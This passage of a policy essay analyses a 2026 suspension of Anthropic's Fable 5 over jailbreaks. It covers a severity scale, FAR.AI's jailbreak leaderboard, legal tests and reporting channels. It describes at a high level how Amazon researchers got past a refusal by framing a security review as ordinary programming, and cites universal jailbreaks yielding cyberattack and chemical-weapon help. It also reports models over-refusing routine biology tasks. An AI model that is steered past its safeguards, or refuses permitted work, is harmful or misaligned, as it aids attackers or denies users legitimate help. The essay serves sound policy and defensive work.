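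Attackers could have used the technique on the public model for three days at most, because the suspension kept everyone off Fable 5 while Anthropic worked on the fix. But it also left all of Anthropic's customers without the model for 19 days.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order's letter gave no details of the security concern. Press and industry accounts supply most of the officials' side, including AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of a WIRED report, and Recorded Future's *The Shift*, a security company's blog post. They conflict with Anthropic's account on several points:

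| Point in dispute | Officials, as reported | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreaks exposed | Restricted abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology | Minor software flaws that other public models could also find |
| Who found them | The National Security Agency (NSA) found ways to disable the safeguards | Amazon researchers found one narrow technique |
| Anthropic's response | It refused to patch a critical vulnerability | It moved quickly to block the technique |
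| Condition for Fable 5's return | Proof that nobody can bypass the safeguards | A fix for the reported technique, since perfect resistance isn't possible today |

The two sides may have been discussing different jailbreaks. Anthropic's posts cover Amazon's report and don't mention the NSA. If the NSA got dangerous answers about biology, Anthropic's point about minor software flaws doesn't address them. Outsiders can't tell how serious the NSA's findings were without details of what it obtained.

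The alleged refusal is also hard to judge, because neither of Anthropic's June posts mentions a request for a fix before the order arrived. Anthropic may have thought the behaviour harmless and declined to change it, and officials could fairly have called that a refusal, but this is a guess.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes security researcher Katie Moussouris's description of Amazon's technique. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when they presented the work as ordinary programming. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris disputes that this was a jailbreak. It fits the usual definition because the model had refused the direct request, but that definition doesn't require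 any harm.

Anthropic at first left out a detail that helps the officials' case. Its 12 June statement described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. A script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw, so this code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes. Anthropic then tried the same task on at least eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

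Anthropic called all this routine defensive work. But its list of what its classifiers should block, published after the model returned, includes the automatic generation of exploits and classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use". The same list classes repairing simple flaws as harmless, and finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. The officials therefore had a point that a safeguard had failed to stop something it was meant to stop, though Anthropic was probably also right that this failure gave attackers nothing new.

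CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security professionals sided with Anthropic, calling the export controls misguided and saying the reported jailbreaks showed no unique hacking ability. They could judge only the jailbreaks they knew about, so their assessment neither confirms nor refutes the NSA's findings.

### What the new classifier fixed

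Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much they varied. If exactly 1% got through and each attempt were independent, someone who repeated the technique 69 times would have an even chance of getting past the classifier at least once.

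The 99% applies only to the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise, so a high score was to be expected. It doesn't show how the classifier would handle a reworked version or an unrelated method. Other tests give some broader reassurance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though Amazon's researchers had got past the old ones. Fable 5 also held up in July in FAR.AI's cost-based test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

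The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. If it wrongly blocked an extra one in 200 requests, a programmer who sends 100 a day would run into an extra block every two days on average.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the flaws in Amazon's report and produce the same exploit demonstration, so someone who wanted only those results might still get them from the fallback model. The fix closed the reported route through Fable 5 but probably made little difference to what attackers could do.

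### Can a developer prove that no jailbreak exists?

The condition that AInauten describes is in effect a performance-based requirement that permits no jailbreaks. In its June statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could achieve perfect resistance at present. By the end of the month, it called full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but earlier independent tests support the claim. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system in its review of models released up to October 2025. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 by the end of June, but Amazon's narrow technique would be enough to violate a rule against all jailbreaks.

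Even if a developer built a perfect safeguard, testing couldn't prove that it was perfect. A model that recognises 100,000 word fragments can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 fragments each. Testers can try only a tiny sample, and an attacker needs just one working prompt that they missed. A mathematical proof would need an exact definition of the attacks it rules out. Herzog and colleagues had such a definition for their malware detector, but it covered only attackers who add material to an app. Nobody has a comparable definition of all the ways to ask for something dangerous.

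Hacking is also hard to guard against because the same request can be harmless or harmful. Willison thinks it absurd to treat repairing code as a jailbreak, since programmers use these models to fix bugs, and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. A model that never revealed a flaw to an attacker would also have to hide flaws from the people who need to fix them. Anthropic aims to block high-risk security work for everyone on Fable 5 until it has better ways of giving access only to people it can trust.

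A developer can always eliminate a model's jailbreaks by withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did for 19 days. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied that standard to every developer. The standard could also discourage developers from looking for jailbreaks, because each one they found could lead to a recall.

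Anthropic's alternative is to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to find, and use monitoring to catch the attacks that succeed. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to support this monitoring. Security companies already have to manage flaws they can't eliminate. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the security industry took two decades to learn that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so organisations know what to fix first.

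Officials seem to have dropped the demand for proof, if they ever held to it strictly. They lifted the controls on the same day that Anthropic wrote that full robustness was probably impossible. By then Anthropic had promised several other things:

- designated government partners would get early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards;
- it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes;
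- it would provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- it would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Most of these are commitments to a process, like the duties in the state laws, but they rest on a company's promise. Anthropic says it wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order had no transparent process or clear technical basis.

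### The case for a strict standard

The officials' position is easier to defend as a demand for great caution than as a demand for proof. Developments Today's *Government Pressure Meets the Limits of Model Security* notes that Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that a jailbreak could become a matter of life or death. AI Frontiers warns that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk domains. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* objects that companies now decide for themselves how much protection is enough and often put profits first.

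The argument can be put as a calculation. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, H the harm of a catastrophe, p₁ the chance of that catastrophe if the developer releases the model, and p₀ the chance if it doesn't. Release is worthwhile only if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × H

Suppose a release is worth $5 billion and the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The release is then worth it only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than one in 1,000. A developer can't show this by reporting that testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, since they may have missed one. If the developer has to prove its case, it should withhold the dangerous ability, or perhaps the whole model, until it has better evidence. This standard is very strict, but a developer could meet it without making jailbreaks impossible.

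Much of the Fable 5 dispute was about p₁ − p₀. For software flaws that GPT-5.5 can also find, the difference is close to zero, and a recall mainly deprives defenders of a good tool. For help with a biological weapon that no other model can give, the difference could be nearly as large as p₁. A jailbreak that unlocked such help would be a much better reason for a recall than the jailbreak in Amazon's report.

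### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. By the end of June, Anthropic had started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published an early version soon after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

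A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
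| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but a jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. A secret, narrow jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, even though the first might have revealed a critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

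Graders can correct for this by raising the level. The draft's reasons for raising it include a single output severe enough to need a response by itself, a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others. Graders can't lower the level, so a company can't calculate a high score and then decide that the problem is less serious. However, a lenient grader could still give low scores on the individual axes. This is easiest for capability gain, because the grader chooses which existing tools to compare against.

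If we accept Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would apparently rate CJS-0, however easy or well known it was, because other models could do everything in the report. An official who suspected that the technique could also reveal flaws no other model can find would score capability gain higher, and might give it a rating several levels above Anthropic's. Using the scale, both sides would at least have known to test whether the technique could reveal such flaws.

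Anthropic illustrates the changing baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In three examples, a jailbroken AI model finds the flaw, and its behaviour is essentially the same each time. Two examples involve an imaginary model in that month, when no other tool can find the flaw, so the jailbreak is serious. The third involves a present-day model. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak falls to CJS-0.

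This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because closing a jailbreak achieves little if attackers can get the same result elsewhere. A law requiring developers to fix every jailbreak rated high or above could keep the same wording for years while what it required changed with the available tools. But the requirements would mostly loosen, since public tools keep improving. Suppose five companies release models with similar new hacking abilities and similar weaknesses. The first jailbreak could be rated critical, while the other four might score zero for capability gain because attackers already had the first. Each company could then argue that fixing its own model would make no difference, even though fixing all five would.

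Anthropic also intends the scale to guide how quickly it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids, the company promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It has set up a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

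The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 grading proposal is meant for the wider industry. Ferreira compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The three criteria in Ferreira's headline closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, but the fourth, discoverability, is missing. If the Forum also left discoverability out of the scoring, a jailbreak's rating wouldn't rise when someone posted it online, even though many more people could then use it.

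The Frontier Model Forum gives the idea broader support than Anthropic's draft had. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, its executive director listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI or DeepSeek, whose models had some of the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests.

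## Can a legal test keep up with attackers who change?

A law that requires a result needs a test to measure it, and the test can go out of date even if the wording of the law doesn't. FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, is close to something a regulator could adopt. It has a documented method, a pass mark and results for four competing models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the accompanying Minimal Standard, or use the standard to decide which models need closer testing.

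### FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues adapted most of their 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of the 67 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. Another 21 add supporting material around the request, 17 change its form, and six are follow-up messages to send after the model's first answer. The team drew 1,000 combinations of techniques at random, and one experienced tester built another 500 by hand.

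They tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 on each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. To count as universal jailbreaks, the remaining attacks had to work on half of another 24 requests, and then on three-quarters of all 72.

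| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

A fixed list of mostly public techniques was enough to reveal a gap of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class. Old attacks are therefore worth including in a legal test as long as some developers haven't defended against them.

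The two weaker models did better on biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either. Both had blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, but none of the plain requests about explosives or hacking. This suggests that their developers could have protected the other subjects too. Other methods can also work, since GPT-5.6 Sol rarely blocked explosives requests that early and still withstood the search.

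A test that a company sets for itself can miss all this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's rule that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries to be released. When FAR.AI sent each of its 360 requests to Grok 4.5 ten times without any jailbreak, the model gave a harmful answer to 15 of the requests, or one in 24. xAI's queries may be harder or easier than FAR.AI's, but a model could evidently pass such a test and still cost only $58 to jailbreak.

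### What finding nothing proves

Since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, it couldn't estimate the average cost of finding one and calculated a lower bound instead. Suppose a share p of all the attacks in the pool would work. The chance that n random attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that no more than about one attack in 333 works. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 333 tries on average. If each try costs c dollars, the bound is

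average cost of finding a universal jailbreak ≥ c × n/3

This bound rises with the number of failed attacks, even if the model stays the same. Testers who stopped after 100 attacks would have reported a tenth of the cost. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and subject in which it found no working attack, including Grok 4.5 on biology, so readers can't tell from the figure which of them is strongest. The figure is also an average. If one attack in 333 works, somebody who tries 100 has a 26% chance of finding one that does.

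The bound doesn't cover attacks from outside the pool, such as the automated adaptive methods that FAR.AI left out. On 3 August, about three weeks after FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, AI Frontiers reported that a universal jailbreak had made the model help with cyberattacks. The model had passed the Minimal Standard, but FAR.AI had warned that passing wouldn't show that it was safe from other attacks.

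FAR.AI's automated judge may also have hidden some weaknesses. A comparison with human reviewers showed that it missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and not count as universal. The real effect is probably smaller, because the judge should miss fewer full, clear answers, and because the expert-guided attacks did produce ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. But a regulator that used this judge with a strict cut-off could pass a model that should fail.

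### Other tests a law could use

A law could require testing by people who revise their attacks as they go, so the attacks would stay current without any change to the law. Gray Swan has run 19 public contests since September 2024, about one every six weeks, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. It hides the models' names, so a developer's reputation shouldn't affect how hard contestants try.

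The result depends heavily on who does the testing, as the gap between FAR.AI's random and expert-guided attacks shows. A developer that chose its own testers could hire inexperienced ones or give good ones too little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A regulator could choose the testers and set a minimum number of hours. It could also check their skill by having them attack a model whose weaknesses it already knows.

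A minimum attacker cost would be simpler to write down, but the measured cost depends on how testers calculate it. For Grok 4.5 on hacking, FAR.AI's announcement gives a cost of $24. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who screens each attack cheaply before testing it properly, and $954 for one who doesn't. The same model could therefore pass or fail a legal minimum of $500 depending on the formula. The calculation also includes the developer's price per query, so doubling that price would double the measured cost of an attack without improving the safeguard.

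Even $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 that the example safety case discussed earlier allows a novice. Proving a much higher figure would be expensive because, by the formula above, testers have to spend about three times the bound they want to establish. Showing that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million would take about $3 million of failed attacks for each model and subject. A large developer could afford that, but it would learn nothing about attacks outside the pool.

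People will find jailbreaks, but a legal deadline for fixing them is meant to shorten the time they remain usable. The deadline can stay the same for years even as the jailbreaks change. It could also be shorter for more severe jailbreaks, using a severity scale such as the one Ferreira describes. Developers currently set their own timetables for fixes and, according to AI Frontiers, don't guarantee that they will act on a report.

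This duty is easy to game if the time to fix is measured only from when a developer accepts a report. If a company receives ten reports, fixes five in three days each and ignores the rest, its average time to fix is still three days. To prevent this, an outside body would have to record when each report arrived and count the jailbreaks that remain open. It would also have to test each fix with new variants, because a developer could block the exact prompt in the report and leave similar ones working.

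The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) made a broader proposal in June 2026. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. Developers would report:

- results on shared benchmarks, for each type of biological risk, with false positive rates;
- how easily testers got past the safeguards, and how the model performed once they had;
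- separate results for each main way of offering the model, since a company may protect its public chatbot better than its service for programmers;
- how their safeguards will get stronger as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse;
- how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.

The last two recommendations are to give vetted researchers wider access as models improve and to add other oversight when a developer relaxes the model's own restrictions for these researchers.

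GovAI's proposal covers more of the problem than a single pass rate does, and it would make it harder for a developer to publish only the results for its best-protected product. But developers could still train on the shared benchmarks, and GovAI has only sketched the "safeguard levels" that would show which attackers a system can resist. GovAI also notes that current tests mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release. FAR.AI's test, for example, doesn't show whether a developer would have banned the attacker's account before the search finished.

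| Possible legal test | Who measures | How often it changes | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known techniques, as in FAR.AI's standard | An outside tester | FAR.AI promises periodic revisions, and testers can draw new combinations at any time | Train on the listed techniques, or refuse nearly everything on the subject |
| Adaptive attackers | Experts or contestants | The attacks change during every test | Choose weak testers, or limit their time and access |
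| Minimum attacker cost | A tester using an agreed formula | The formula needs revising as prices and tools change | Raise prices, or argue for a favourable formula |
| Maximum time to fix | Developers now, an outside body in future | Each report brings a new case, while the deadline stays fixed | Ignore reports, play down their severity or block only the exact prompt |
| GovAI's common standard | Developers, using shared benchmarks | Developers reassess after new findings, but GovAI's summary sets no timetable for the benchmarks | Train on the benchmarks |

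### Leaked tests and false positives

Developers can train on any test they have seen, so Scale Labs, like Gray Swan, uses private prompts for its safety leaderboard. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted copy of its report before publication so they could fix the weaknesses. That was responsible, but a good score on those attacks will now mean less.

FAR.AI can easily draw new combinations, since more than 100 million are available. A regulator could also reuse some old attacks alongside new ones of similar difficulty. If a model blocks 99% of the old attacks but only 80% of the new ones, its developer has probably trained on the old test.

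A developer could also prepare a special version of its model for the test, much as Volkswagen did with its cars. SecureBio, which tests models before release, asks for versions as close as possible to the ones customers will get, with the same safeguards. After release, testers could buy ordinary accounts and repeat part of the test to check that the versions match.

FAR.AI's test included no harmless requests, so it can't distinguish a precise safeguard from one that refuses anything that sounds alarming. Fable 5 blocked all 360 harmful requests before the model could answer, even without a jailbreak. That result is much less impressive if Fable 5 also blocks ordinary questions about chemistry.

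Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. This stops a model from coming top by refusing everything. But a developer can still offset refusing more harmless requests by refusing more harmful ones, because the score is combined. Scale Labs publishes the two results separately, which would suit a law better because each could have its own limit.

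The limit on false positives is partly a political choice. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them as agents. The models missed many disguised dangerous biology tasks and refused a significant share of routine ones. Refusal rates varied so much between companies that the paper concludes there is no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. It argues against holding a public chatbot to the same standard as a restricted service for verified scientists. A single limit for both would leave the chatbot too permissive or the scientists unable to work.

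### Letting researchers report jailbreaks

A deadline for fixing jailbreaks achieves little if developers never hear about them. AI Frontiers reported in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who found that the same technique worked on another company's model might not be free to tell that company.

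Other developers did less. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI either had no programme for reporting security flaws or had one that excluded jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Developers may have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them. A strict deadline could give them another reason not to know. The law would therefore have to require developers to accept reports as well as act on them.

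Researchers need protection too, because looking for harmful answers usually breaches a developer's terms of use. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre and Appel proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Researchers would send a standard report to a central body, which would pass it to every company affected. The report would include how to reproduce the flaw and how often it produces the harmful result.

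Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would grade each report, notify governments and all affected developers at once, and keep the details secret for a limited time while the developers work on a fix. It would then publish how often people broke each model and how long the fixes took. FAR.AI tests models for developers and could benefit from stricter rules, but the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has handled security flaws in conventional software this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre.

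Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking on Fable 5 shows that developers can accept more openness. Anyone can submit a report without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers attributes this openness to pressure from the government's suspension of the model, and notes that Anthropic's programme for weapons jailbreaks remains closed. Some secrecy makes sense there, because publishing a working jailbreak too early could help someone build a weapon. A clearing house would also need very good security, because it would hold many unfixed jailbreaks.

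### A sample clause

A law could combine several of these tests by fixing the duty and leaving the attacks to a regulator. An invented clause might read:

> A developer must keep a covered model's safeguards able to pass the regulator's current test. The regulator must replace the test's attacks at least every three months, keep them secret, and use testers who can revise their methods. The test must limit how many harmless requests the safeguards refuse. If a model fails, or the regulator confirms a reported jailbreak, the developer must fix the weakness within the time set for its severity or suspend the affected ability. Passing the test is not a defence to a negligence claim.

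Developers would object that they can't prepare for a secret test. The regulator could answer much of this objection by publishing the types of attack, pass marks and deadlines, and keeping only the prompts secret. A model could still pass in March and fail in June because the testers had improved. But the clause gives its developer time to fix the weakness before any penalty, and suspending one ability is milder than taking the whole model offline, as happened to Fable 5.

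Some lawyers might say a regulator that changes a test every three months is changing the law without the usual procedure. The Environmental Protection Agency set a partial precedent for changing tests when it responded to Volkswagen by adding unannounced driving conditions under an existing regulation. Adding new prompts for the same types of attack seems similar. A new pass mark or a new subject is a bigger change and would probably need formal approval, which could take many months.

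The regulator would also need good testers. It could hire outside organisations, test them on models with known weaknesses, and rotate them so that no developer could learn one team's habits. If it hired poor testers, every developer would pass and the clause would do little except create paperwork. Publishing each team's results on the models with known weaknesses would at least show which testers were poor.

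The last sentence of the clause is there because of what happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. If passing the test protected developers from lawsuits, they would have less reason to look for attacks the test left out. For the most dangerous abilities, a test and the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough, so the regulator might have to require developers to withhold those abilities from the public even if the safeguards pass.

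Open-weight models are the hardest case, because their developers can't fix a jailbreak or suspend an ability after release. Applied literally, the clause would ban releasing any covered model's weights. Exempting these models would preserve their benefits for researchers and small companies, but attackers could then use them to avoid the safeguards that the clause requires everywhere else. Legislators would have to decide whether to exempt them when defining a "covered model", even if the test were revised every three months.
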